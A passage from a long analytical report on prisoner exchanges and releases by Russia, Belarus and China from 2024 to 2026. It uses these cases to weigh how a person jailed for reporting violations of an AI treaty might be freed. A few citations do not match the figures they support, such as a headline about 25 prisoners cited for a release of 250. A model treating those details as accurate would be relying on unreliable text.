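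In July Russian courts hurried through the trials of Gershkovich and Alsu Kurmasheva, a Russian-American radio journalist, and sentenced both on the same day. Russian officials had said they would exchange only convicted prisoners, but they evidently waive this rule when it is inconvenient, since they also released Moyzhes and Patrick Schöbel, neither of whom had stood trial.

Belarus added another German to the deal. On 24 June one of its courts sentenced Rico Krieger, a former Red Cross employee, to death. The authorities announced the sentence on 19 July, and President Alexander Lukashenko pardoned him on 30 July. OSW suspects that the court acted at the Kremlin's request to push Germany into releasing Krasikov. Scholz had approved the release more than two weeks before the sentence, which makes this less likely. Belarus may still have wanted to make it harder for Scholz to change his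 mind.

In the last week of July, Russian prisoners began to disappear from their prisons. Chanysheva's husband arrived with a parcel for her, learned she was gone, and searched three jails and another prison without finding her. Pivovarov's wife was not sure her husband was free until he phoned from Ankara, nearly two hours after the Russian plane had landed.

### Why the treason prisoners' passports mattered

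The sources agree on the treason prisoners' second citizenships. Novaya Gazeta Europe describes Kara-Murza as a British citizen and Moyzhes as a citizen of Russia and Germany, and Euromaidan Press identifies Lik and Voronin as Russian-Germans. This fits the White House's count of three American citizens, Kara-Murza, five Germans, and "seven other Russian citizens, all political prisoners in their own country". The five Germans must be Krieger, Schöbel, Lik, Voronin and Moyzhes. None of the seven other Russians had been convicted of treason or espionage. Three had run regional offices for Navalny, three had criticised the war in Ukraine, and Pivovarov had led a banned pro-democracy group.

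None of the four treason prisoners is known to have exposed a breach of an international agreement. Kara-Murza, an opposition politician, had denounced the war. Lik was a teenager when the authorities accused him of photographing military sites in the southern city of Maykop and emailing the pictures to a foreign state. Agents arrested him at Sochi airport when he and his mother were planning to move back to Germany, where he had lived as a young child. Moyzhes was a lawyer who helped Russians apply for German residence permits.

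Voronin's case is the most useful comparison because it is the only one of the four about classified information. He owned a consulting company in Moscow, and the authorities accused him of passing secrets to the University of Zurich and to German intelligence. The accusation grew out of their case against the journalist Ivan Safronov. Voronin flew to Germany on 1 August, but Safronov was not among the 16.

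Voronin had German as well as Russian citizenship, which gave Germany a reason to ask for him that it did not have for Safronov. Scholz defended the exchange partly by citing Germany's obligation to protect its nationals, and German negotiators had asked for as many Germans facing harsh sentences as they could get. Shcharansky also had a second citizenship, from Israel, when he left East Germany in 1986.

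A second passport can also be the reason for an arrest. The journalist Sergey Parkhomenko suggested that Russia had seized Moyzhes as a hostage because he was also a German citizen. Stanovaya writes that Russia had gone to great lengths over the previous two years to collect prisoners it could exchange. If Parkhomenko is right, Moyzhes's German passport was the reason for both his arrest and his release after little more than two months, so his case should not encourage people jailed for other reasons.

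The pattern also does not amount to a rule, because four people are a small group and Western governments may have asked for treason prisoners without foreign passports and been refused. An American official would not discuss the bargaining over individual names. According to Euromaidan Press, Putin had never before agreed to exchange people who were solely Russian citizens with the West. That can be true only if one excludes the Vienna exchange of 2010, when he was prime minister and Dmitry Medvedev signed the pardons. Medvedev's remarks in 2024 hint at how Russian leaders weigh such cases. According to DW's *Russian prisoner swap* (2024), he said he would like traitors to "rot in dungeons", but that getting back people who had worked for Russia was more useful.

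An AI treaty reporter would probably have only one passport, because governments are wary of giving people with a rival state's citizenship access to secrets. The reporter would then have to get onto the list the same way the seven dissidents did.

### How the dissidents got onto the list

The idea of a broad exchange went back to March 2023, when Carstens and James Rubin, another State Department envoy, proposed "enlarging the problem". They reasoned that a longer list of prisoners would give more governments something they wanted. Biden approved the plan shortly before Gershkovich's arrest.

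After Navalny's death, the list had to include people whose release Scholz could defend to German voters. Germany asked for a number of political prisoners, including former associates of Navalny, and the final list included three people who had run his regional offices. The Americans added Kara-Murza, a permanent resident of the United States who had won a Pulitzer Prize for his columns in The Washington Post. American officials saw him as a partial substitute for Navalny, whose release could give Scholz a moral reason to free Krasikov.

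This selection method favoured people with a public reputation. Yashin was a well-known politician, and Orlov co-chaired Memorial, a human rights organisation that had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Skochilenko was an artist whose offence, putting anti-war messages on supermarket price labels, was easy to explain to foreigners. A German chancellor would find it harder to justify releasing a murderer in exchange for an unknown engineer convicted of espionage in a closed trial, even if the engineer had revealed something more important.

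Russia refused to release Marc Fogel, an American teacher, when American officials asked for him in the Griner talks and again in 2024. Pozirk's *Chancellor Scholz* reports that no Belarusian political prisoner was on the list, although Belarus took part in the exchange and held about 1,400 of them by OSW's estimate. OSW put the number in Russia at 760, and Chatham House put it at 1,200. Even on the lower count, the seven dissidents freed in the exchange were less than 1% of Russia's political prisoners. Yashin said Navalny's lawyers were among those who should have been freed with him.

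The exchange did not reduce the number of political prisoners for long, if at all. A year later the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info counted more than 1,500, according to Society for Threatened Peoples' *Prisoner exchange with Russia one year ago (August 1)* (2025). Earlier counts may have used different definitions, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### The objection to freeing a murderer

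Khangoshvili's relatives in Germany said through their lawyer that it was a "devastating message" for his killer to be free less than five years after the murder, according to Aussiedlerbote's *After the prisoner exchange, debate on the release of the zoo killer*. Khangoshvili had come to Germany for safety, and his family had seen a German court establish who killed him. The Kremlin did not confirm that Krasikov worked for the FSB until the day after he returned to Russia.

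Amnesty International's German section welcomed the releases less warmly than the government did, objecting that the deal equated a murderer convicted in a fair trial with people jailed for speaking freely. Some members of the Christian Democratic opposition worried that Russia would arrest more Westerners to exchange for its agents. They also disliked the legal precedent set when the justice ministry asked prosecutors to let a murderer go.

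Government spokesman Steffen Hebestreit said ministers had weighed the state's interest in enforcing Krasikov's sentence against the freedom, health and in some cases the lives of innocent prisoners (Meduza's *German authorities’ decision to hand over Krasikov to Russia ‘not made lightly’* (2024)). Scholz also cited solidarity with the United States, and said the opposition leader, Friedrich Merz, had agreed with the decision. Justice minister Marco Buschmann called the release "a particularly bitter concession", according to *Bitter concession* (2024). DW's *Germany debates prisoner swap* (2024) reported two days later that German politicians were mostly relieved the exchange had worked.

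Navalny had died while Berlin was deliberating, and prison doctors had told Kara-Murza that he had about a year and a half to live because of two earlier poisonings. This danger to the prisoners is a strong answer to the complaint that Krasikov should have served his sentence, but it does not address Baerbock's worry about people whom Russia might arrest or kill in future. A person close to the Kremlin told The New York Times that bringing Krasikov home would show other agents that "we won't leave you behind". If so, the release made future killings abroad a little less risky for the agents who carry them out.

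A government asked to rescue an AI treaty reporter would face the same objection, since the jailing state would want back someone it valued highly. The rescuing government might also have to persuade an ally to release that person, as Biden had to persuade Scholz. Gershkovich's newspaper and family pressed for his release for 16 months, and Biden took up his case personally. A foreign engineer might not receive as much help.

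### Exile without consent

Three of the freed Russians spoke to the press in Bonn on 2 August. Yashin said he had told people since his first day in prison that he did not want to be on any exchange list. "This is my expulsion from Russia against my will," he said, according to DW's *Released Russians say swap deal was a 'difficult dilemma'* (2024). In Ankara, he had first wanted to buy a ticket back. He had also been warned that he would meet Navalny's fate if he tried to return, according to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye-led prisoner swap frees prominent figures* (2024).

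Both Yashin and Kara-Murza had refused to ask Putin for a pardon. Officials gave Kara-Murza a statement of guilt and remorse to sign. He refused, telling them that he was guilty of nothing and considered Putin a usurper and a murderer, but Putin still pardoned him.

Unlike Igor Sutyagin in 2010, Kara-Murza did not know that an exchange was coming, so nobody could use other prisoners' freedom to put pressure on him. Russia had probably accepted the list by then, and it could hardly remove him for refusing to sign without endangering Krasikov's return. The Russian lawyer Ivan Pavlov had pointed out before the exchange that a pardon does not require a request, citing the release of the Ukrainian pilot Nadiya Savchenko. A prisoner who expects to be exchanged therefore has some reason to refuse to confess, although refusing is much easier for someone as famous as Kara-Murza.

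Not all the freed dissidents shared Yashin's anger. Pivovarov said life "was given to me again" and hoped the exchange would encourage others still in prison. Kara-Murza had been certain he would die in prison. Yashin believed the deal had saved several lives, which made his own release painful, because he thought seriously ill prisoners should have gone in his place. That may not have been possible, since the two sides had negotiated particular names and Russia may have been glad to be rid of him.

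Pavlov thought Putin had divided Russians into desirable citizens, whom he brought home, and undesirable ones, whom he sent away. Putin's condition for releasing Navalny, that he never come back, fits this view. On the flight to Ankara, the agent escorting Kara-Murza told him to take a last look at his country. Kara-Murza laughed and replied that, as a historian, he knew he would return.

Yashin arrived in Germany without a passport for foreign travel. Security officers had taken his Russian identity card when they arrested him, and the one he carried on arrival was not valid. He expected the German authorities to solve the problem soon. OSW predicted that Russian propaganda would brand the exiles as Western spies. The exiles could also be targeted under Russia's July 2026 law against citizens abroad who evade charges at home.

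## Releases from Belarus and Russia in 2025 and 2026

In Ankara, governments secured prisoners' release mainly by freeing other prisoners. Since then, the United States has won hundreds of releases from Belarus by lifting sanctions, and in 2026 Russia freed two Americans without getting anyone back. Sanctions relief could matter to someone jailed for treason, because a government that wants to help may have sanctions it can lift even if it holds nobody the jailing state wants.

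### Sanctions relief for Belarus

John Coale, President Donald Trump's special envoy for Belarus, has been negotiating with Alexander Lukashenko since 2025. Trump told him to win the release of hundreds of prisoners, including human rights workers, activists, journalists and lawyers, according to Reuters' *US-Gesandter* (2026). The Russian newspaper Kommersant counts at least six visits by Coale and about 500 pardons. Those pardoned include the opposition leader Maria Kalesnikava and the Nobel laureate Ales Bialiatski.

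On 11 September 2025 Lukashenko freed 52 political prisoners, some of them citizens of other European countries, according to the Ukrainian outlet Novyny.LIVE. On 13 December he pardoned another 123 people, most of whom went to Ukraine (Babel's *Lukashenko released 25 political prisoners after negotiations with the US*). In return the United States eased its sanctions on potash, a fertiliser ingredient that Belarus exports.

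Belarus released the largest group, 250 people, in March 2026. In exchange, the United States agreed to lift sanctions on two state banks and the finance ministry, and to take the main potash producers off a sanctions list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belarus frees 25 prisoners in exchange for the U.S. lifting some sanctions* (2026). Both deals included potash sanctions relief, perhaps because the relief came in stages.

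Coale met Lukashenko again on 15 September 2026, and Belarus freed 25 people the next day. The United States lifted sanctions on Lakokraska, a paint manufacturer, and Bellesbumprom, the state timber and paper group. Coale also promised to press American banks to release tens of millions of dollars in frozen Belarusian assets. Belarus freed fewer people this time in return for sanctions relief for smaller companies, but neither government has published anything like the flat rate that West Germany paid per prisoner.

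The table lists these releases alongside published counts of political prisoners. Most of the counts come from Viasna, a human rights centre banned in Belarus. A dash means there is no figure for that date or no deal took place.

| Date | Freed by Belarus | What Belarus or its allies received | Political prisoners still held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | 52 | Relief for the airline Belavia | About 1,300 (autumn 2025) |
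| 13 December 2025 | 123 | Relief for potash exports | – |
| March 2026 | 250 | Relief for two banks, the finance ministry and potash producers | – |
| 28 April 2026 | 3 | Prisoners, in an exchange | Over 830 |
| June 2026 | – | – | Nearly 870 |
| End of August 2026 | – | – | 889 |
| 16 September 2026 | 25 | Relief for Lakokraska and Bellesbumprom | 886 or 887 |
| Late September 2026 | 15 | Unknown | – |
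| After late October 2026 | – | – | 888 |

### Whether new arrests refilled the prisons

The number of political prisoners in Belarus fell by nearly a third in a year, from about 1,300 to 888, according to figures Kalesnikava gives in HeadTopics' *Politische Gefangene in Belarus*. The drop of about 410 is close to the 416 people Belarus freed from December 2025 to late September 2026. If all 416 were on the monitors' lists, the number of newly listed prisoners roughly equalled the number who left the lists for other reasons, such as completing a sentence.

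But all of the decrease came before May 2026. Between late April and the end of August, when there was no large release, the count rose from just over 830 to 889, or by about 14 a month. At that rate, it would take less than two months to replace the 25 people freed in September. The count after late October was almost the same as in August, although Belarus had reportedly freed 40 people in between.

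Lukashenko denies that he has people arrested to build up an "exchange fund". He told a meeting of judges that when the Americans raised the subject, he answered sharply that anyone who breaks the law will go to jail. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the exiled opposition leader, told the Associated Press that he treats people as "bargaining chips" whom he can trade and then replace. The counts show that repression continued during the talks, but they cannot settle this dispute, because the figures would be much the same if the government jailed critics for other reasons. Viasna may also learn of some cases long after the arrest. Kalesnikava wants the European Union to check whether repression has eased and to negotiate on that basis, so that Lukashenko cannot win concessions with new prisoners.

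Prisoners could not rely on the timetable either. In June 2026 Tsikhanouskaya told Reuters that American officials had informed the opposition that further releases would be delayed. Lrytas covered the Reuters report in *„Reuters“: JAV informavo Baltarusijos opoziciją, kad kalinių paleidimas kuriam laikui atidėtas* (2026). Coale denied the report, according to RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, but the next announced group left three months later.

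In September Coale said he expected hundreds more to go free in about a month and thought everyone might be out by the end of the year. Kommersant reports 15 pardons later that month, and the count of 888 shows that hundreds had not left by the end of October. The number of prisoners Viasna considers especially vulnerable, because of age, illness or harsh conditions, grew from 170 in June to 185 at the end of August, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Belarus releases 25 political prisoners in exchange for US easing sanctions* (2026).

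### A treason prisoner among the 25

Belarus freed Andrei Aliaksandrau, a journalist and media manager, on 16 September 2026, after about five years and eight months in custody. The authorities had arrested him in January 2021 and accused him of paying protesters' fines. In October 2022 a Minsk court convicted him of treason and several other offences, and he was serving a 14-year sentence when he was released. There is no sign that he held a second citizenship.

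His release is therefore an exception to the pattern in Ankara, where every treason prisoner also had a Western passport. Several hundred people were freed, so he may not be the only exception. The form of the negotiations probably helped him. Coale was bargaining for political prisoners as a group and did not have to justify each name by giving up a murderer or a spy. A government that negotiates for a large group can include people it would never have asked for individually.

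An AI treaty reporter in Belarus would first have to get into that class. This was easier for Aliaksandrau because he was a well-known journalist and rights groups could see that his case was political.

### The exchange of 28 April 2026

Prisoner exchanges continued alongside the sanctions deals. On 28 April 2026, ten people were exchanged at the Belarus-Poland border, five in each direction. Belarusian state media said intelligence agencies from seven countries took part in the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Belarus releases Polish journalist, Warsaw frees Russian archaeologist in complex prisoner swap*.

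The best-known prisoner was Andrzej Poczobut, a journalist and a leading member of the Union of Poles in Belarus, which Lukashenko's government has outlawed. He had spent 1,860 days in custody. A court had sentenced him to eight years in 2023 for inciting ethnic hostility and calling for action against national security, not for treason. Reuters describes him as a Belarusian of Polish origin, but Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, called him a compatriot, much as West German leaders had spoken of East Germans. Coale said two other Poles were also freed. Poland did not name them but said one was a priest.

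As part of the exchange for Poczobut, Poland gave up Alexander Butyagin, a Russian archaeologist. Polish officers had detained him in December 2025 while he was travelling from the Netherlands to the Balkans, because Ukraine accused him of unauthorised excavations in occupied Crimea. A Warsaw court had approved his extradition to Ukraine, where he faced up to ten years in prison, and his lawyers were planning an appeal. Because of the exchange, Ukraine lost its chance to try him.

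The other two people the eastern side released were Moldovans held in Russia. TASS's *Moscow trades Moldovan spies for Russian archaeologist Butyagin, soldier's wife* (2026) reports the FSB's claim that they had entered Russia in 2025 with forged documents to gather intelligence. They told investigators that a Moldovan intelligence officer had recruited them, but the FSB insisted that they were career officers themselves. President Maia Sandu of Moldova welcomed them home as "two Moldovan citizens".

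They were not treason prisoners on either account, because they were foreigners in Russia. They had been in custody for little more than a year at most, while Poczobut had been held for five. Their case fits the pattern of the Vienna and Cuba exchanges, in which intelligence services took care to recover their own people, though the wait was much shorter.

Russia and Poland also described the deal differently. The FSB said it had traded the two Moldovans for Butyagin and the wife of a Russian soldier stationed in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Polish leaders presented the deal as a trade of Butyagin for Poczobut. Both descriptions can be true, since each government could emphasize the part it liked best. Three other people went east, and the first reports did not name them.

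### Poczobut's return to Belarus

In their first conversation after the exchange, Poczobut asked Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, whether he could go back to Belarus. Tusk told him that the decision was his alone. RFE/RL reports that Poczobut kept his Belarusian passport in the exchange, while the Belarusian opposition site Charter97 says he obtained one after his release. Either way, he had a Belarusian passport, which many exiles lack.

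Poczobut crossed the border into Belarus on 8 September 2026 and posted a photograph of himself in Grodno, his home city. Before leaving, he said he was going home to people he had not seen for five years. He told a reporter that he often woke expecting to be back in his cell, and that he sometimes felt again like a thing for others to move around (TVN24's *Andrzej Poczobut wrócił na Białoruś*).

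Poczobut spent a week in Belarus, mainly in the Grodno region, and nobody arrested him. He saw his father for the first time since 2021 and attended the opening of a Polish school. Security officers tried to inspect his phone but found it locked. He told the Polish news agency that he had noticed no car following him but could not tell whether anyone was watching. Kurier Wileński's *Poczobut wrócił do Polski* (2026) reports that he drove back to Poland on 15 September. He said he wanted to go to Belarus again and would decide after a trip to the United States and Canada.

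His colleague Andrzej Pisalnik, who lives in exile in Poland, had predicted that Poczobut would be fairly safe. In Kurier Wileński's *Poczobut powrócił na Białoruś* (2026), Pisalnik argued that Lukashenko wanted the West to draw him away from Moscow and ease sanctions, and would not risk a quarrel by arresting Poczobut. The timing supports this argument, since Coale was in Minsk for talks with Lukashenko on the day Poczobut drove out, and an arrest that week could have ruined the deal for the 25. But this protection lasts only as long as Lukashenko wants something from the West. The Union of Poles was less confident about its own members' safety and, two days before Poczobut's trip, postponed its congress until March 2027 for security reasons.

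Mikola Statkevich, a former presidential candidate, was in the group of 52 that Belarus took to the Lithuanian border in September 2025. He got off the bus, refused to cross and went back to prison. Poczobut accepted expulsion and returned about four months later, which turned out to be a much less punishing way to insist on a right to live in his own country. Statkevich could not have known that Belarus would let anyone return.

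Belarus does not always exile the prisoners it frees. Of the 250 people freed in March 2026, 235 stayed in the country and 15 were deported. In September, however, the authorities took the freed prisoners to Vilnius and confiscated some of their passports, which Pavel Sapelka, a lawyer with Viasna, called "forced deportation". Someone deported without a passport cannot make the journey Poczobut made.

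### Ksenia Karelina and Laurent Vinatier

Russia continued to exchange prisoners one for one in 2025. Ksenia Karelina, a dual Russian-US citizen, was serving 12 years for treason because she had given about $52 to a charity that helps Ukraine. The US government called the charge ludicrous. Russia released her in April 2025, a little over a year after her arrest, and the United States released Arthur Petrov, a Russian-German accused of smuggling American electronics, in return.

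Karelina is the clearest case since the Ankara exchange of a treason prisoner freed from Russia, and she too had a second passport. The man sentenced to 13 years for giving 50 euros to the Ukrainian military had done much the same thing, but no foreign government is known to have bargained for him. An American passport does not guarantee a quick release either. The Independent's *Who are the Americans still in Russian custody?*, published when Karelina left, lists several people still held, including Eugene Spector, a Russian-born American sentenced to 15 years for espionage four months earlier.

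Laurent Vinatier, a French political scholar, advised a Swiss organisation that mediates conflicts. Russian authorities arrested him in Moscow in June 2024 for collecting military information without registering as a "foreign agent", and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025 the FSB also charged him with espionage, which carries 10 to 20 years. In January 2026 Putin pardoned him, and France released Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax.

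On 19 December a French journalist asked Putin about Vinatier at a press conference, and Putin said he knew nothing about the case. Within days his spokesman announced that Russia had made France an offer, and Vinatier was home about three weeks after the press conference. Publicity may have helped, but Russia also had a reason to hurry, because the United States wanted France to extradite Kasatkin over suspected links to a ransomware group.

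France and Poland each traded a prisoner whom an ally wanted to put on trial. Neither had to overturn a sentence imposed by its own courts, as Germany in effect did for Vadim Krasikov. Releasing such prisoners is therefore comparatively easy domestically, though the ally may object.

### Robert Gilman and Stephen Hubbard

Robert Gilman, a former US marine, had been in Russian custody since January 2022. Police took him off a train in Voronezh for alleged drunken behaviour, and he was accused of kicking an officer. Later convictions for assaulting prison staff brought his total sentence to ten years. In August 2026 Putin pardoned him on humanitarian grounds. Trump said in a statement quoted by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, "Russia asked for no one in return."

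Gilman was seriously ill. An analysis reposted by Black Country Radio cites reports from the week before that he was close to death, and an American official who called the release a "goodwill gesture". His illness may have been enough reason to release him, since his death in custody would have embarrassed both governments. But he left just before American negotiators came to Moscow, and the analysis concludes that Putin hoped for diplomatic favours in return.

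Hubbard's release came much closer to being in return for something identifiable. He was a retired teacher from Michigan who had lived in the Ukrainian town of Izium since 2014. Russian forces captured him in April 2022. In October 2024 a Moscow court sentenced him to six years and ten months for fighting as a mercenary, a charge that the US government considers fabricated.

On 18 September 2026 Trump signed an act of Congress, named after the late senator Lindsey Graham, that was to impose new sanctions on Russia from 18 October. On 16 October he waived most of them, citing the national interest (NV's *Trump calls supporters of sanctions against Russia 'stupid people'* (2026)). The trade specialist Dmitry Grozoubinski reviewed the act section by section and concluded that Trump had waived "all the parts that actually did anything" (Grozoubinski (2026), in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just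 Cancelled*). Shortly before the waiver, Trump had announced a deal to import Russian diesel. At a meeting in St Petersburg on 21 October, Putin told Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, that Hubbard was already at the airport.

Trump said that the United States "gave nothing in exchange". That is true of prisoners, since no Russian went home, but his own explanation of the waiver contradicts it in any broader sense. In posts reproduced in The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Bonkers Claim About His Putin Sweetheart Deal*, he wrote that new sanctions would have brought the talks about Hubbard to "a complete and total halt". Kurt Volker, Trump's first-term envoy for Ukraine, calls sanctions relief "just another sort of payoff" in ABC News' *Trump says US gave Russia nothing to free an American* (2026). Analysts cited in the same article expected the full sanctions to cost Russia billions in energy revenue.

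It is less certain that Trump waived the sanctions mainly for Hubbard's sake. The White House also said the sanctions would get in the way of peace talks, and the Los Angeles Times' *Russia releases detained American Stephen Hubbard* links the diesel deal to high fuel prices before the midterm elections. Trump claimed Hubbard would otherwise have spent another 20 years in prison, but Hubbard had less than five years left even if his sentence ran only from the day of the verdict. Billions of dollars would be a very high price for sparing him those years. More likely, Trump already wanted to avoid the sanctions, and Hubbard's release gave him a popular reason for a decision that members of both parties had attacked.

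When Russia freed the American teacher Marc Fogel in February 2025, political scientists writing in Good Authority were already arguing that concessions over Ukraine marked a shift in how presidents bring prisoners home. Fogel's release is a weaker example of this shift than Hubbard's, because the United States also released Alexander Vinnik, a Russian accused of money laundering, in that deal.

### Russians with only one passport

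Between the Ankara exchange and December 2026, Russia is not known to have released any treason prisoner with only Russian citizenship in a deal with a Western government. Karelina was also an American citizen, and Vinatier, Gilman, Hubbard and the two Moldovans were foreigners. Belarus released Aliaksandrau in the same period, so the lack of Russian cases cannot be explained simply by authoritarian governments refusing to release citizens convicted of treason.

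Coale asked Lukashenko for political prisoners in general and had a mandate to free hundreds, while Trump asked Putin for individual Americans. Russia still held around 20 Americans in late 2026, along with several western Europeans and a Japanese journalist arrested for espionage in October, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by Novyny.LIVE. A Russian engineer jailed for treason would have to compete with these prisoners for the attention of governments that have a duty to help their own nationals.

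The article also describes a change inside Russia that might help some prisoners. The FSB once had a monopoly on exchanges, but after 2022 Putin let military and foreign intelligence, the foreign ministry, his envoy Kirill Dmitriev and the businessman Roman Abramovich arrange them too. A government seeking a prisoner's release can now try another negotiator if it makes no progress with the service that made the arrest. But these newer negotiators have traded foreigners for economic and diplomatic favours, and none has yet freed a Russian convicted of treason.

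The article recommends that Western governments trade people only for people and keep prisoners out of talks on the war, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster TSN. It warns that Russia could otherwise escape its isolation while it goes on fighting. This rule would protect sanctions policy but prevent the kind of deal that freed Aliaksandrau.

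## China: foreigners exchanged, citizens rarely released

An agreement on AI would achieve little without China, whose companies build some of the most capable systems outside the United States. A Chinese engineer jailed for reporting a violation would be held by a government that bargains over prisoners less often than Russia or Belarus and usually denies having bargained. In its two best-known recent deals, China freed foreigners to get its own citizens back. It has also let some Chinese dissidents go abroad, most of them more than twenty years ago.

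### The two Canadians and Meng Wanzhou

On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States wanted to try her for misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Nine days later Chinese officers detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, on national security grounds. Kovrig was a former diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, and Spavor arranged trips to North Korea. Both stood trial for espionage in March 2021. That August a court sentenced Spavor to 11 years, but Kovrig's judges never announced a verdict.

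Meng settled with American prosecutors on 24 September 2021. She accepted a statement of facts about her dealings with the bank but pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors agreed to suspend the case and withdrew the extradition request. She flew home the same day, and the two Canadians left China within hours. The Canadians had spent two years and nine months in custody, while Meng had spent nearly all her time in Canada on bail in her own house.

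No government called this an exchange. The White House denied any link between the cases, and Beijing said that the Canadians had confessed and that it had released them on bail for medical reasons. The timing makes both statements hard to believe, but they allowed American prosecutors to say they had settled the case on its merits and spared China from admitting that it had taken hostages. The drawback for future prisoners is that a government can hardly promise another trade after denying the first.

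Spavor later claimed that China had jailed him because Kovrig, without Spavor's knowledge, had passed on what Spavor told him about North Korea to the Canadian government and its allies. Kovrig denied any wrongdoing, and the Canadian government reached a settlement with Spavor. Anyone who talks to an inspector under an AI agreement could face the risk Spavor described, because the informant cannot know who will receive the information next, and a prosecutor may treat the last recipient as the intended one.

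### The exchange of November 2024

On 27 November 2024 China released three Americans and the United States returned three Chinese prisoners. The table draws mainly on *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years* (Tucker, Madhani and Lee, 2024) and *Biden's big clemency move and a prisoner swap with China* (Cercone, 2024). Where the date of arrest is missing, time in custody runs from sentencing.

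| Prisoner | Freed by | Charge or conviction | Sentence | Time in custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Swidan | China | Drugs | Death | 12 years |
| Kai Li | China | Espionage | 10 years | 8 years 2 months |
| John Leung | China | Espionage | Life | Over 3 years |
| Xu Yanjun | United States | Economic espionage, trade secret theft | 20 years | 6 years 7 months |
| Ji Chaoqun | United States | Acting as an unregistered Chinese agent | 8 years | About 6 years |
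| Jin Shanlin | United States | Child pornography | 8 years | At least 2 years 4 months |

Beijing had the most reason to want Xu back. He was a deputy division director in the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and had tried to obtain aircraft engine designs from GE Aviation. Belgian authorities arrested him in April 2018, when he came to meet a GE Aviation employee. By then, the FBI was writing the employee's messages to him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States. The ministry also recovered Ji, an agent Xu had directed, who had collected background reports on possible recruits in America and joined the US Army.

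The Americans got back at least one of their own informants. Leung had gathered intelligence on China for the FBI, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV's *From A Chinese Patriot To American Spy*. The Chinese ministry had said much the same in 2023, adding that an American agency recruited him in 1989 and promised him $1,000 a month (The Standard's *China publishes backstory of US spy jailed for life*). Li's family called the charges against him political, and a UN working group found his detention arbitrary. All three men were American citizens.

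The US government's first statement named the three Americans but left out the Chinese prisoners, so Bloomberg's *Three Americans released from Chinese custody in prisoner swap* (2024) had to rely on an unnamed source to report that there had been an exchange. Senator Jeff Merkley, who co-chaired the congressional commission on China, said in an interview posted by his office, *Three Americans have been freed from prisons in China*, that the administration had not told his committee what China was getting. President Joe Biden had commuted the three Chinese prisoners' sentences on 22 November, "in the national interest". Cercone found the documents on the Justice Department's website.

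Beijing was quicker to announce the return of its citizens but did not name them. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that the United States had "wrongfully detained" all three and that China would never give up on its citizens. She did not mention that one was a career intelligence officer. She also said that the United States had sent back a fugitive who had fled there many years earlier, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 28, 2024* (2024). China evidently wants fugitives as well as spies, which gives a Western government something else to offer. But freeing a prisoner this way could mean sending someone else to prison.

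Three Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in western China, left on the same plane as the Americans. One was Ayshem Mamut, the 73-year-old mother of Nury Turkel, a Uyghur-American activist and former member of the US religious freedom commission. The White House confirmed that her departure was part of the deal (Rai, 2024, *Mother of high-profile Uyghur activist allowed to leave China*). Biden had mentioned her to the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at two summits a year apart, according to Deccan Herald's *Inside a secret plan to bring Uyghurs trapped in China*. Police then visited her at home and flew with her to Beijing, along with the other two Uyghurs, a man and his daughter.

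Their departure shows that Beijing will sometimes include people who are not American citizens in an exchange. But it is weak evidence that Beijing would release someone jailed for treason. Mamut was living at home, though the authorities had barred her from leaving the country, and no court is known to have convicted her of anything.

An earlier exchange may have taken place in September, when China freed David Lin, a Californian pastor who had served nearly 20 years for contract fraud. According to the Arabic-language outlet Al Wakeel News, Politico reported that Lin's release was also part of an exchange, perhaps the first in recent history in which the United States gave up a Chinese citizen for an American. Neither government had mentioned an exchange when Lin came home.

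### A seismologist held for espionage

After the November exchange, the White House declared that every American wrongfully detained in China was home, which was true only of those officially designated as such. On 5 November, three weeks earlier, Chinese authorities had arrested Youlin Chen at Beijing's airport as he prepared to fly back to Boston. Chen, a Chinese-born seismologist and an American citizen since 2011, had published research on detecting North Korean nuclear tests.

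No other prisoner in China has done work so closely related to monitoring a treaty. Chinese officials have questioned Chen more than 100 times about the seismic traces of North Korea's nuclear tests, his wife told Reuters (*China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests*). He was held for more than 13 months before he could see a lawyer. Eric Lebson, a former American security official who advises the family, believes China wants to learn from Chen how to hide its own tests. One method is to explode the device in a large underground chamber, which weakens the shock wave. The United States has accused China of doing this in June 2020.

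Lebson speaks for one side, and China has published no evidence. But if he is right, a state may keep an expert for a reason other than punishment or deterrence. An engineer who knew how inspectors find undeclared AI training runs would be similarly useful to interrogators, and releasing the engineer would return that knowledge to the inspectors.

President Donald Trump raised Chen's case with Xi in May 2026. In September he raised it again, along with the case of Min Zin, a Myanmar-born American scholar whom China had detained in June on suspicion of spying. In November, Beijing had yet to begin discussing either man's release, according to International Business Times UK's *Republicans Urge Trump To Press Xi Over Two Jailed Americans* (2026). An aide brought up both cases at that month's summit in Shenzhen. Early in December the authorities moved Min Zin to a criminal detention centre,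 apparently to prepare for a prosecution, The Standard's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* (2026) reported. A Chinese engineer would lack what both men have, an American passport and the attention of a president who says his administration has freed 115 Americans held abroad.

### Dissidents sent abroad on medical parole

Chinese law allows seriously ill prisoners to serve their sentences outside prison. From the 1990s, the government used this medical parole to send political prisoners to the United States. This suited Beijing because the conviction stood and officials could present a concession to Washington as an act of mercy. But the prisoner's sentence was still running, so returning to China could mean going back to jail.

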